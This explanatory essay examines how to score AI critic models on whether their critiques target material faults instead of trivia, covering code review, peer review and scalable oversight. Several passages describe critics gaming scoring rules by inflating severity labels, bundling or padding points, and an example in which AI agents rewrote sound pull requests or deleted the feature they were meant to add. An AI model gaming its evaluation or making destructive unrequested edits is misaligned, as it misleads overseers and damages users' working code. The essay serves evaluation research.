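# Measuring whether AI critiques target what matters rather than trivia

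## Why a correct critique can still miss what matters

A critic model is an AI model prompted or trained to identify and describe faults in a piece of work. Programmers run critic models on software changes, scientific conferences have begun to run them on papers, and AI companies run them on the answers of other AI models. A critique is everything a reviewer, human or AI, writes about one piece of work. Every sentence in a critique can be true while the critique omits the fault that should have changed the decision about the work, so judging a critique takes more than checking its accuracy.

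In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) ask which of two critiques of the same faulty program is better. One correctly describes a serious bug but also makes a false claim. The other contains no outright errors but raises only two minor quibbles.

Someone deciding whether to run the program should usually prefer the first critique, because they learn about the bug from it, even though checking the false claim takes some time. The second critique doesn't mention the bug. But the first can be worse if the reader believes the false claim and rewrites code that worked, or can't tell the true claim from the false one and discards both. McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI asked paid contractors separate questions about each critique: whether it missed any clear and severe problem, whether it caught one particular bug already on record, whether it contained a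 nitpick, and whether it contained a fake problem. The contractors also ranked the critiques overall.

Answering questions like these requires dividing a critique into points. A point is one claim that one thing is wrong or missing. A false point reports a problem that does not exist; papers on AI often call this a hallucinated problem. Materiality is how much a correct point matters to the quality of the work or the decision about it. A nitpick is a correct point with little or no materiality, such as a remark on naming or layout.

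### Where critic models work

Software teams commonly change shared code through pull requests. A pull request is a proposal to merge a set of changes into another version of the code, usually the main one (GitHub, *About pull requests*). A reviewer comments on particular lines, then approves the changes, requests further ones, or leaves general feedback without doing either (GitHub, *Giving reviews*). Besides finding bugs, *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) lists improving the code, passing on knowledge and keeping the team aware of what is changing as purposes of review, so a comment that finds no bug can still be useful.

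Critic models are now routine in code review. Newman and colleagues surveyed 2,590 developers at a large multinational software company, and 93% had seen an AI review bot comment on pull requests they were reviewing. Often an AI tool also wrote the code. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, identified 248,641 GitHub pull requests with an AI author and at least one AI reviewer. People may have reviewed some of those too, since the dataset doesn't record human reviews.

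In peer review, independent experts report on a scientific paper, and an editor or committee decides whether to publish it. The experts are mostly unpaid, and there are not enough of them. The AAAI conference on artificial intelligence received nearly 29,000 submissions for 2026, about twice the previous year's number (Verma, 2026, *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?*). The organisers added one clearly labelled AI review to the human reviews of each of the 22,977 papers that went to full review. *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) calls this the largest deployment to date. Individual reviewers use AI as well. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) attributes both uses to AI making papers easier to produce while the supply of human reviewers does not grow to match.

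The third setting is checking AI answers. Companies train chat models partly by having human reviewers compare several answers to the same request, then pushing the model towards the kind they preferred. As the answers improve, the remaining mistakes become harder for reviewers to see. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) describes CriticGPT, a model the company built to write critiques for these reviewers to consult.

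One CriticGPT critique mixes an important point with minor ones. ChatGPT had been asked to write a function that opens a file only if it is inside a folder named "/safedir". Its program checked whether the file's full path began with "/safedir". CriticGPT correctly objected that this was insecure, because a file in a different folder named "/safedir-old" would also pass. But it also complained that the program opened files only for reading, which might not suit other uses, and it ended by insisting that all the issues had to be fixed. McAleese and colleagues, who reproduce the critique, note that it catches a real vulnerability but overstates the severity of the other issues.

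### Four properties of a point

Much of the earlier research on AI reviewers of papers compared verdicts rather than individual points. It measured whether the model gave scores similar to human reviewers' or recommended accepting the same papers. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, object that two reviews can reach the same recommendation while raising entirely different problems. Human verdicts are also an unreliable standard. In 2014 and again in 2021, the machine-learning conference NeurIPS sent about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees, and each time, each committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted.

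Kim and colleagues therefore had scientists rate each criticism separately, in a fixed order. The scientists first judged whether it was correct, meaning that the problem really existed in the paper and the reviewer had stated it clearly. If it was correct, they rated it as significant, marginally significant (which included typos and matters of style) or not significant, meaning that the review would be better without it. They judged whether the reviewer had given enough evidence only if the criticism was at least marginally significant. This order meant that experts didn't have to weigh the importance of something untrue. But because false criticisms received no rating for importance, a false alarm about a typo looks the same in the data as one about a ruined experiment.

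Code reviewers usually add a fourth property, that the author can act on the point. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) puts *actionable* first in its definition of useful feedback. Each of the four properties can fail while the other three hold, and most of the examples come from the "/safedir" program.

- **Correct.** A reviewer warns that a path containing "..", the usual way of stepping up out of a folder, will get past the check. The reviewer quotes the relevant line and recommends resolving the path first. This would be a serious hole, but the program already resolves the path before it runs the check.
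- **Material.** A reviewer remarks that the function's name, `get_file_object`, could be more descriptive, and suggests a better one. That is fair enough, and no decision about the program turns on it.
- **Supported by evidence.** A reviewer calls the prefix check insecure and names a safer function, without giving any path that would get through. The advice is sound, but to the author it looks exactly like a confident false point, and the author has to do the work of telling them apart.
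- **Actionable.** A reviewer of a study of a past flood shows, with references, that nobody measured the river beforehand and that the main conclusion depends on such measurements. The authors cannot go back and take them.

The flood example also shows why "actionable" and "material" need separate judgements. The authors can do little about the point beyond weakening their claims, but it may be the most important sentence in the report for an editor deciding whether to publish.

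Evidence deserves more weight when the reviewer is a model, because a model can easily produce fluent but false criticisms. In an example that Kim and colleagues reproduce, an AI reviewer argued that a method for simulating molecules could break down numerically. It quoted the manuscript, the authors' source code and the documentation for the software library the code used, so a reader could check the point without redoing the reviewer's work.

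### Why counting correct points rewards nitpicks

Research on critics often uses two measures, precision and recall. Precision is the share of a critic's points that pass a given test, such as being correct. Recall is the share of the faults on a reference list that the critic finds. Suppose a program has four serious faults and a critic writes ten points about it. Nine points are correct, but eight of those are nitpicks and only one concerns a serious fault. Precision is 90% if points only have to be correct, but 10% if they also have to concern a serious fault. Recall of the serious faults is 25% in both cases, because the critic found one of the four.

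Of the two critiques from the beginning, the first makes one correct point out of two, and the second makes two out of two. The second therefore scores higher on both the number of correct points and precision. Only a measure of whether a critique identifies the serious bug would rank the first one higher.

A critic that earns credit for every correct point can raise its score by listing trivial ones. Almost any program contains a name that could be clearer, and almost any paper contains a sentence that could be shorter. Serious faults are scarce, and finding one may require understanding how the whole thing works. *CR-Bench-v2* (2026), a test of AI code reviewers, addresses this by classifying each point as a match for the known bug, a "valid suggestion" (which includes correct remarks on style and readability), or noise. If the first two classes were counted together, a critic that never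 found the bug could get a perfect score.

Measuring only recall also encourages long lists. McAleese and colleagues found that a critique was more likely to catch a bug when it made more claims. They thought this unsurprising, since a longer list is more likely to include any particular problem, as well as a nitpick. A critic that flagged every line of a program would have very high recall but be useless.

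A review's severity is no better a guide than its length to whether it catches what matters. In *Major Revision, Minor Accountability*, Hamroun (2026) had four AI models review 200 articles from leading journals, and 75.6% of the reviews recommended major revision or rejection. When Hamroun planted one serious flaw in each manuscript, the models' detection rates ranged from 17.0% to 60.5%. Published articles can deserve major revision, so the first figure alone doesn't show that the models were wrong. But the two figures together show that a demanding review can still miss a serious flaw.

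### Material to what, and to whom

Whether a critique is correct depends mostly on the work itself, but whether it matters also depends on what the work is for. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, an account of OpenAI's later code reviewer, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) give the example of a typo in a comment in someone's personal research notebook. Pointing it out may do more harm than good, even though the typo is real. A typo in a published table of drug doses would be worth pointing out. For this reason, Trębacz and colleagues think users should be able to instruct the reviewer to report only the most critical and certain faults, as many faults as possible, or anything in between.

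Human reviewers have long handled this with labels. Google's *How to write code review comments* suggests "Nit" for minor things, "Optional" for ideas the author may decline, and "FYI" for remarks that need no action now. It warns that without labels, authors may treat every comment as mandatory. Some AI reviewers also label their comments. The widely used CodeRabbit heads its comments with phrases such as "Potential issue", "Refactor suggestion" or "Nitpick". These labels record the tool's own classification, which the author or the team may disagree with. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb decline to treat them as an ordered scale of severity.

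Someone has to decide which points are material, and every candidate has weaknesses. Authors know their work best, but they have an interest in reviews that require little work from them. Li (2026), in *Is AI review better than human review?*, accepts this objection and also doubts that editors can do the job, because they seldom read a paper as closely as its authors or dedicated reviewers do. Outside experts have less at stake than authors, but the scientists in the study by Kim and colleagues agreed less often on how significant a point was than on whether it was correct, partly because the scale offered three answers for significance and two for correctness. OpenAI's contractors also often disagreed about which of two critiques was better overall, though they agreed more when they had a description of a known bug to compare the critiques against.

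### Supervision with limited attention

The problem is most pressing where people use AI critics to supervise other AI systems. Scalable oversight methods help people supervise AI work they could not evaluate well alone. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) cites a 2016 definition about making good use of limited human oversight and a 2022 definition about supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the relevant skills. A critic model could help in both cases by noticing faults the supervisor would have missed and directing the supervisor to the parts of the work that need attention.

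The second kind of help disappears if the critic reports everything. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) treats a supervisor's attention as a scarce resource, and every point the critic raises uses some of it. Trębacz and colleagues reason that the expected benefit of seeing a finding should exceed the effort of checking it plus the expected damage from a false alarm. A true nitpick can fail that test because the supervisor has to read it and work out that it is a nitpick, but learns almost nothing from it.

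A critique takes more time when people have to answer it as well as read it. Journals normally require authors to respond to each point in a review, and Li describes an AI producing more than 30 bullet points on a single paper. Authors at the AAAI conference did not have to respond to each point in the AI reviews. Li reports that they preferred the AI reviews to the human ones in more of the survey's categories, but still named weak big-picture judgement, nitpicking and excessive verbosity as the AI reviews' three main weaknesses.

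Developers make similar complaints. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 54% said that, at least half the time, AI comments failed to catch all the important issues, 53% said they were too wordy or complex, 42% said they nitpicked, and 35% said they were inaccurate. These are impressions from one company, and nobody checked them against the code, but they suggest that trivia is at least as common a complaint as error. The effects of trivia can also outlast the version of the tool that produced it. One developer told the researchers that early versions of the review bot had been so noisy that people were going to ignore it, and a supervisor who stops reading critiques will miss the serious ones too.

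A supervisor who keeps reading can also mistake activity for scrutiny. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports on 36 people overseeing AI agents. They tested the code and looked over its results, but none of these checks turned up the evidence that would have revealed a hidden defect. Their confidence stayed about the same across tasks, even though their success at finding defects varied considerably. The study did not test critiques, but working through twenty accurate nitpicks could leave a supervisor feeling that they had examined the work.

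The harm trivial comments do depends on who has to deal with them. Some of the developers whom Newman and colleagues interviewed felt freer to nitpick now that code authors often pass review comments on to an AI agent. Trębacz and colleagues likewise accept an over-sensitive checker when training a code-writing model, because the aim is to catch as many mistakes as possible and no developer has to read each finding. But for the reviewer they gave to developers, they accepted somewhat more missed bugs so that people would keep reading its findings.

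## How importance can be built into a score

Any score for critiques depends on a decision about how much each fault matters, even if all faults count equally. An invented example helps show how scoring rules differ.

A proposed change to a program has five faults. One is severe because it lets outsiders read private files. The other four are trivial, such as unclear names. Critic A reports the severe fault and a problem that doesn't exist. Critic B reports all four trivial faults but not the severe one. Anyone deciding whether to release the program would probably prefer A's critique.

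### Precision, recall and F-scores

If every fault counts equally and a point only has to be correct, critic A has a precision (P) of 1/2 and a recall (R) of 1/5, while critic B has a precision of 4/4 and a recall of 4/5.

The usual way to combine the two is the F-score:

F_β = (1 + β²) × P × R / (β² × P + R)

β sets how much recall counts relative to precision. They count equally at β = 1, which gives the common version, called F1. Raising β favours recall, and lowering it favours precision. The score stays close to the smaller of precision and recall, so perfect precision can't make up for very low recall. A's F1 is 0.29 and B's is 0.89.

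B scores higher than A at any β because it has both higher precision and higher recall. At β = 2, A scores 0.23 and B scores 0.83; at β = 0.5, they score 0.38 and 0.95. The choice of β matters when one critic is more precise and another finds more faults, and *CODEREVIEWBENCH* (Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) reports that it changes the ranking of real review tools. But β only sets how much missed faults count relative to false points, so it can't account for some faults mattering more than others.

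Evaluators combine precision and recall because each is easy to raise alone. A critic can raise its recall by listing many points, or its precision by making only the points it is sure of. If it makes no points, its precision is zero divided by zero, so the evaluator has to choose a value. OpenHands' *The Verification Stack* (2026), a toolmaker's account of its own review bot, counts pull requests with no suggestions as having perfect precision. That is reasonable when a change has nothing wrong with it, but it would also give perfect precision to a bot that never commented.

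In *Towards Practical Defect-Focused Automated Code Review*, Lu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested review systems on past code changes that had caused losses at the video company Kuaishou. They measured how often a system reported the fault behind the loss, and what share of its comments were irrelevant or wrong (the false alarm rate). In one set-up, built on the model LLaMA 3.1 70B, they added a second pass that re-scored comments and dropped the weak ones. The false alarm rate fell from 84% to 37%, but the share of costly faults reported also fell, from 20% to 2%. Their index combining the two measures, which works like F1, dropped from 17.5 to 4.3 out of 100.

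Recall also depends on who wrote the reference list. *Beyond Rating* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compares AI reviews of papers with several human reviews of the same paper. It calculates recall against only the human review that the AI review matches best, because human reviewers notice different things and it seems unfair to expect one review to cover them all. Suppose that in the invented example one human reviewer had listed only the severe fault and another only the four trivial ones. Both critics would then score 100%, because each would match one of the reviewers completely.

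An incomplete list also distorts precision, because a correct point that isn't on the list looks false. Zhang and colleagues describe experts reviewing the same 50 pull requests several times. On each pass, the experts found real issues missed in the previous one, with no sign that the list was nearing completion.

### Weighting faults by severity

The most direct way to make importance count is to give each fault a weight, meaning a number for how much it matters:

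weighted recall = total weight of the faults found / total weight of all the faults

If the severe fault has a weight of 10 and each of the four trivial faults has a weight of 1, the total weight is 14. Critic A found only the severe fault and scores 10 out of 14, or 71%. Critic B found only the four trivial faults and scores 4 out of 14, or 29%. This reverses the ranking from an unweighted count.

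Recently published scores of this kind use quite different weights. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (Kumar, Bararia and Raj, 2026) gives critical bugs a weight of 4, high-severity bugs 2, medium ones 1 and low ones 0.5. *Can AI Review Improve Paper Drafting?* (Wu, 2026) gives major concerns about a paper a weight of 3, moderate ones 2 and minor ones 1. In the invented example, the winner depends on which scheme's top and bottom weights are used.

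| Weight of severe fault : trivial fault | Weighted recall, critic A | Weighted recall, critic B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 : 1 (the invented example) | 71% | 29% |
| 4 : 0.5 (Kumar and colleagues) | 67% | 33% |
| 3 : 1 (Wu) | 43% | 57% |
| 1 : 1 (no weighting) | 20% | 80% |

Critic A leads only if the severe fault weighs more than the four trivial ones combined. Wu's weights favour major concerns, but not by enough to put A ahead. Which row is right depends on how many unclear names someone would put up with to learn about the leak, and a bank and a hobbyist could reasonably disagree about that. No experiment on the critics could therefore establish the right weights.

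Weighting by severity reversed the ranking of two models in a published comparison. Kumar and colleagues tested two Anthropic models on 150 code changes, and the smaller, Claude Haiku 4.5, had a higher F1 than the larger, Claude Sonnet 4.6 (0.365 against 0.343). Partly on this evidence, they advise developers to use smaller models for review. But Sonnet had the higher severity-weighted F1 (0.543 against 0.485). It matched fewer of the known bugs overall, though a larger share of what it reported was right. A team mainly worried about critical bugs could see these results as a reason to pay for the larger model.

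Weights can also make almost no difference to a score. Wu ran panels of AI reviewers on 20 computer-architecture papers and compared their comments with those of the original human reviewers. Weighted recall averaged 0.88 and plain recall 0.85, and the two correlated at 0.99 across the papers. The panels found most concerns of every kind, and the weights ran only from 1 to 3, so the two scores had little room to differ.

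An alternative to weighting is to report recall separately for each level of severity, as *PRISM* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) does for critical and minor flaws in papers. In the invented example, A would have 100% critical recall and 0% minor recall, and B the reverse. Readers can then decide for themselves how much each level matters. Someone still has to decide which flaws are critical, and the AI judge in *PRISM* agreed only modestly with experienced reviewers on this, scoring 0.35 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The judge did much better on whether a paper's flaws were real.

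Weighted recall, like plain recall, does not penalize extra comments, so a critic that listed all five faults and fifty imaginary ones would score 100%. Wu's panels show a milder form of the problem. Going from four AI reviewers to ten raised weighted recall from 0.75 to 0.88, but it also raised the number of comments per paper from 38 to 94, and the number that matched no human concern from 9 to 29. Some of those 29 may have been good points that the human reviewers missed, but the paper's author would have to read them all to find out.

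Inflated severity is a danger whenever the weights come from the critic's own labels. AI reviewers do seem to lean that way. Where an AI comment in Wu's study matched a human one but carried a different severity label, the AI's label was the higher one 233 times and the lower one 99 times. This didn't raise the weighted recall, because Wu takes the weights from the human comments. (An AI model assigned those labels too, after reading the human reviews.)

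A weighted F1 is harder to protect from gaming because it also needs a weight for each false point, and a false point has no real fault to take a weight from. If the critic's own label is used instead, the critic can mark its doubtful points "low" and lose very little score when they turn out to be wrong.

### Rating importance only after correctness

A staged rule turns the sequence that Kim and colleagues used for reviews of papers in *Nature* and its sister journals (correctness, then importance, then evidence) into a score. In its simplest form each answer is 1 or 0, and the score of a point is the product:

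score of a point = correct × important × well supported

Multiplying the marks for correctness, importance and evidence gives a critique a score of zero if it fails on any one of them, so excellent evidence can't compensate for triviality. This is the main difference from adding the marks, where a well-documented remark about a variable name could outscore a thinly documented report of a leak.

Suppose all the correct points in the invented example come with good evidence, and the trivial faults fail the importance test. Half of critic A's points then pass every stage, and none of B's do. But if the evaluator lowers the threshold so that a remark on naming passes as marginally important, B scores 100% and A still scores 50%. The score therefore still depends on the evaluator's judgement of importance, now expressed in the wording of a question instead of in numerical weights.

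The share of points that pass is a form of precision, and a critic can raise it by making fewer points. If a program had ten serious faults and the critic reported only the one it was surest of, it would score 100%. Counting the points that pass, instead of taking their share, removes this incentive but lets the critic add weak points without penalty. Either way, a staged rule needs a separate measure of what the critic missed. For code, *CR-Bench-v2* reports both the detection rate for known defects and the share of comments that are useful.

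### Subtracting the cost of attention

None of these rules charges the critic for the reader's time. A net value does:

net value = total weight of the faults found − (reading cost × number of points) − (penalty × number of false points)

Suppose the score subtracts 1 for the time it takes to read each point, and another 2 for each false point because of the extra work it causes, such as hunting for a bug that isn't there. Critic A earns 10 for the severe fault, then loses 2 for reading time and 2 for the false point, which leaves 6. Critic B earns 4 and loses 4 for reading time, so it scores 0, the same as a blank page, even though all its points are accurate.

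If the severe fault had a weight of w instead of 10, A's net value would be w − 4 and B's would still be 0, so B would come out ahead if w were below 4. With a weight of 10, A stays ahead until the penalty for a false point exceeds 8. A penalty that high might be realistic if false alarms led people to rewrite safety-critical code that worked. If an AI agent handles the comments and reading time counts for nothing, B's critique is worth 4, and the severe fault has to weigh more than 6 for A to win. Two people could agree on every fact about the two critiques and still rank them differently, because all of these numbers depend on what each person wants and what their time is worth.

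The test that Trębacz and colleagues apply to a single finding has the same structure when written as a formula:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of human verification − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Here P stands for probability, since a reviewer doesn't know in advance which of its findings are right. With the numbers from the example, a finding is worth reporting when its probability of being correct is greater than

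(reading cost + penalty) / (weight + penalty)

The break-even confidence for the severe fault is 3/12, so a critic should report it even if it is only a little more than 25% sure. For a trivial fault it is 3/3, so the reader gains nothing overall from the report even if the critic is certain. A critic that uses one confidence threshold for all its findings will therefore withhold some severe faults it suspects, report some trivial faults that aren't worth reporting, or do both.

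A critic that chooses its own weights can easily exploit this rule. Calling an unclear name a severe fault lowers the threshold for mentioning it from 100% to 25% and raises the value the critic receives for it from 1 to 10. Critic B could exploit the rule more subtly by combining its four trivial remarks into one long point. Its reading penalty would fall from 4 to 1 and its net value would rise from 0 to 3, though the reader would have just as much to read. Basing the penalty on word count or reading time instead of the number of points would prevent this.

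Some benchmarks include penalties in a broader scoring formula. *SWE-PRBench*, a 2026 test of AI code reviewers, gives recall a weight of 0.40 and precision 0.25, adds smaller amounts for qualities such as being actionable, and subtracts for fabricated and redundant comments. The formula has no separate term for severity. The deduction for fabrication depends on the fabricated share of the comments, so a critic could shrink it by adding harmless remarks. A further deduction, for too many comments that are merely plausible, limits this tactic. With eight coefficients in one formula, it is hard to tell what a difference between two scores means for people using the tools.

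### Scoring only the top k points

A busy reader may look at the first few points and skip the rest. Evaluators can imitate this by scoring only the top k points, where k is a small number such as three. At k = 1, critic A has a weighted recall of 71% if it lists the severe fault first, and 0% if it leads with the false point. Critic B gets 7% whichever point it puts first. With this method, the order of the points matters, and padding the end of the list doesn't raise the score.

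Wu's tool groups similar comments and ranks the groups by how many AI reviewers raised them and how severe they said the problem was. The top ten groups covered 56% of the human concerns that the tool caught anywhere in its output, compared with 28% for ten groups chosen at random. Lu and colleagues' system filters its own comments. It rates each one from 1 to 7 on whether it is a nitpick, whether the problem is fake, and how critical the issue is. It then discards comments that do badly on either of the first two, sorts the rest by the third, and keeps the top few.

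The concerns a review ranks highest may not deserve their place. Jin (2026), in *What Makes a Good AI Review?*, compared AI reviews of 48 conference papers, produced by six combinations of review system and model, with the official record of how each decision was reached. Jin counted how many of the AI's concerns were presented as decisive, meaning serious enough to block the paper, when the paper had in fact been accepted. The lowest rate among the six was 10%, but for that system's three most severe concerns per paper, the rate was 28%. Its overall rate was low partly because it also raised many minor concerns. For two other systems, at least 90% of the top three concerns were presented as decisive.

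Scoring a review only on the order of its flaws doesn't work well. Besides recall, Phan and colleagues calculate an ordering score in which a critical flaw counts 2 and a minor one 1, each divided by a number that grows the later the flaw appears. They then divide the total by what the same review would have scored with its critical flaws first. A review that lists its one critical flaw fourth, after three minor ones, still gets 0.84 out of 1. Critic B, which found no critical flaws, gets 1. Human reviewers and all five AI systems in the main comparison averaged between 0.97 and 0.98, and Phan and colleagues decline to rank them by this score.

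Top-k scoring gives critics more reason to overstate severity, because points ranked near the top count for more. It also encourages them to bundle several problems into one point, since three long points can hold the contents of ten. When Jin had a second model check which AI concerns matched official ones, the most common matching error involved concerns that combined the shared complaint with additional demands.

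### Scoring the effect on the decision

Weights are a stand-in for consequences, and in some settings an evaluator can judge the consequences more directly by asking whether a point would change, or should have changed, the decision about the work. If the leak of private files is enough to stop the release and unclear names are not, critic A's true point passes this test and all of critic B's points fail. The evaluator doesn't have to decide how many trivial faults equal a severe one, but does have to decide what would justify stopping a release.

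Jin's study does this for papers, using the reasons given by the area chair, the senior reviewer who oversees the decision. Area chairs treated 79 concerns about the 24 rejected papers as decisive. One AI system found 68% of these, compared with 44% of all the official concerns about the same papers. But it presented 49% of its own concerns about accepted papers as decisive, and 52% of those about rejected papers, so its descriptions barely distinguished fatal concerns from lesser ones.

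Across the six combinations, reviews wrongly presented 10% to 55% of their concerns about accepted papers as decisive. A concern counted as wrongly presented if the area chair did not treat it as blocking, but an area chair can overlook a fatal flaw. For most of the systems, Jin also had to infer from a review's wording which concerns it presented as decisive.

A critic can lower this rate by never calling anything decisive, or by adding so many small remarks that the concerns it calls decisive become a smaller share of the total. The system with the 10% rate found only 31% of the decisive concerns about rejected papers. Rewarding a critic for any change in a decision would be worse, since the easiest way to change decisions is to be alarming. The evaluator has to know which decision was right and lower the score for changes in the wrong direction.

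An early experiment with AI judges did have known right answers. In *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques*, Ye, Greenlee-Scott and colleagues (2024) tested reward models, which learn to predict which of two answers people would prefer. They attached an AI critique to each answer and measured whether the reward model chose correctly more often. GPT-4 Turbo's critiques raised accuracy on reasoning questions from 72% to 85% when the reward model was built from a base model, but lowered it from 90% to 87% when it was built from a version of that model with further training. By this measure, a critique's value depends partly on how good the decision would have been without it, so a critic can score poorly because its points are trivial or because the judge would have chosen correctly anyway.

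### Including flawless work

If every item in a test contains a fault, the test can't show whether a critic stays silent when it should. Suppose critic A also makes two false points about every flawless change, while critic B stays silent on those. Each flawless change then lowers A's score by 6, with 2 for reading and 4 in penalties. On one faulty change and one flawless one, A's total is 0. On one faulty change and nine flawless ones, A's total is −48 and B's is 0. Recall is unaffected by A's false points, because a flawless change has no faults to find.

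Test designers have started to include flawless work. *Sphinx* (2026) has 450 faulty and 50 fault-free code changes for each of five programming languages, and the right response to the fault-free ones is "No comment". *SWR-Bench* (Zeng, Shi and colleagues, 2025) includes real pull requests in which the discussion between reviewers and authors led to no changes. The proportion of flawless items matters a good deal, because a critic that always finds something to say loses at most a tenth of the items if one in ten is flawless, and a critic that never comments gets most of them right if nine in ten are.

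The proportion of faulty work also affects how far people can trust an alarm. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, Farrag (2026) had six current models review short programs in matched correct and faulty versions. When the models had to explain their verdict and propose a fix, they rejected 5.9% of the correct programs and accepted 0.8% of the faulty ones. Even at these low error rates, if 10 in every 100 programs are faulty, the models would reject about 10 faulty programs and 5 correct ones, so roughly a third of their rejections would be mistaken. With 30 faulty programs in 100, the share drops to about 12%.

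It is hard to show that work is flawless, and critics look worse than they are when flawed work is labeled correct. With the original labels and scoring, Farrag's six models appeared to reject 20.3% of the correct programs, but many of the programs labeled correct had defects. A first audit of the labels missed defects in 79 programs, which further checks found. The 5.9% figure comes from the corrected labels.

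False points about sound work do more harm when an AI agent acts on them without asking anyone. *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026) describes agents that reviewed and fixed five pull requests that had nothing wrong with them, with 25 runs per model. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed the code in 64% of its runs and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in all of them. Claude Fable 5.1 made unnecessary edits in 80% of its runs, and in the other 20% it deleted the feature the pull request was meant to add. When the agents worked from a separate checking tool's reports, which found nothing to fix, they never changed the code.

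## What programmers count as a useful comment

In code review, the code's author is the obvious person to judge how much a comment matters, because they have to deal with it. Software researchers were asking authors to judge comments well before AI reviewers became common, but they usually asked whether a comment was useful. Usefulness overlaps with materiality, but the two differ in ways that affect much of the later research.

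### The Microsoft interviews

Most later studies build on a definition from Microsoft. For *Characteristics of Useful Code Reviews* (2015), Bosu, Greiler and Bird interviewed seven developers from four of the company's projects. They showed each developer 20 to 25 random comments from recent reviews of that developer's own code. The developer rated each comment as useful, somewhat useful or not useful, explained the rating, and assigned the comment to a type, such as documentation or logic. The researchers relied on these ratings because they considered the person who wrote the code the best judge of whether a comment had helped.

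The developers rated 145 comments and found almost 69% of them useful or somewhat useful. Most comments weren't about whether the program worked, but those that identified functional faults mostly got the top rating. Developers also valued comments about situations where their code might fail, and newcomers valued advice on the team's tools and conventions.

More than 60% of the "somewhat useful" comments concerned documentation, layout, the organisation of the code or other ways of solving the problem. Some developers rated nitpicks about indentation, naming and typos somewhat useful. Others rated them useful, reasoning that fixing them may not be essential but makes the code easier to maintain.

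Many of the "not useful" comments made incorrect points, offered praise, or asked questions to help the reviewer understand the code. Others described work for a later development cycle. Code authors rated these as not useful if they didn't expect to act on them soon, even though the work could be important.

### How nitpicks became useful

The interviews produced too few ratings to train a classifier, so the three researchers labelled another 844 comments themselves. They read each discussion, looked at the code and checked what the author did next. This time they used only two labels, useful and not useful, and counted "somewhat useful" comments as useful because the interviewees had said that even these improved their code. They also counted nitpicks as useful after discussing them with the interviewees, since nitpicks helped with maintenance and often led to changes.

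This was reasonable for a company that wanted to know whether reviews were worth its developers' time. But it removed the distinction in the data that came closest to measuring importance, because a comment about indentation now had the same label as one about a crash. When the researchers independently labelled the same 100 comments, they differed on only three. Their agreement suggests that people can apply the rule consistently, but it doesn't show whether the rule tracks importance.

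The words in the comments reflect the rule. Bosu and colleagues listed words at least twice as likely to appear in useful comments as in not-useful ones, and vice versa. The useful list includes "nit", the usual label for a trivial remark, along with "space", "fix" and "please". The not-useful list includes "why", "how", "fail" and "test". Under the researchers' rule, a question about how the author had tested a component was not useful, even though the answer might be that nobody had tested it.

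Anyone who treats usefulness as a measure of materiality will therefore rank some critics in the wrong order. In the invented example, critic B made four correct remarks about things like unclear names. If the author accepted them all, 100% of B's comments would count as useful. Critic A found the leak of private files but also made a false point, so 50% of its comments would count as useful.

### The change trigger

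To label many comments, the researchers needed a signal they could extract automatically. Developers at Microsoft often submit several versions of a change during review, and in the interviews, useful comments had very often led to an edit near the lines the reviewer had highlighted. Bosu and colleagues therefore tracked each commented line through the later versions and called the comment a change trigger if code near that line changed. They tried distances of up to ten lines. A wide window picked up unrelated edits, while a narrow one missed some edits the comment had caused. A distance of one line worked best.

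According to the labels, 88% of the comments followed by an edit within one line of the comment were useful (the change trigger's precision), and 78% of the useful comments were followed by such an edit (its recall).

The change trigger probably favours small corrections. A reviewer who asks for a clearer name will usually get an edit on that line, while one who points out that the program never checks a user's permissions may get a new function in another file and no change to the commented line. A nearby edit also doesn't prove that the comment caused it. One Microsoft manager wanted to know about a comment, "did it result in a change that wouldn't have been there before". Programmers keep working on their code during a review, and the change trigger can't distinguish edits they would have made anyway from edits the comment prompted.

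Bosu and colleagues used the change trigger as the first test in a decision tree, which classifies items through a series of tests. The next most important test was the discussion's status. Of the comments with the status "Won't Fix", 92% were labeled not useful, though code authors occasionally used that status to postpone a fix they agreed with. The tree also used the number of comments in the discussion, the number of versions the code author had submitted, and the comment's tone.

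Comments that nobody replied to were useful 88% of the time, compared with 51% for comments in longer threads. When authors agreed with a comment, they often made the fix without replying, and many longer threads dealt with questions or incorrect points. But a serious objection to the design of a change is also likely to start a discussion.

The researchers tested the tree by asking five developers to label 125 comments they had recently received. The developers found 97 of them useful. The tree classed 105 as useful, and 91 of those were correct, which gives a precision of 87% and a recall of 94%. These figures are high partly because most of the comments were useful. Calling all 125 useful would have given a precision of 78% and perfect recall. The tree identified only half of the 28 comments that the developers did not find useful.

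Bosu and colleagues then ran the tree on about 1.5 million comments from Azure, Bing, Visual Studio, Exchange and Office. It classed 65.5% of them as useful, with little difference between the five products (63% to 69%). Later papers often cite this result as showing that more than a third of review comments at Microsoft were not useful. But the comments classed as useful include the nitpicks, so the share that should have affected the decision to accept a change was presumably much smaller. That share can't be calculated from these data.

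### Degrees of usefulness at OpenDev

Bosu himself later criticised the two-way label. In *What Makes a Code Review Useful to OpenDev Developers?* (2023), Turzo and Bosu object that it puts a suggestion to rename a variable in the same category as a report of a critical defect. Trivial comments are also more common, so advice based on such labels can encourage them.

OpenDev is a large open-source community, formerly known as OpenStack. Two researchers sorted 2,500 comments from its Nova project into 18 types and labelled each comment as useful or not. A comment counted as useful if the code's author acknowledged the problem, made the suggested change or explicitly put it off. A comment that the code's author ignored counted as not useful, even if it had merit. About 77% of the comments were labelled useful.

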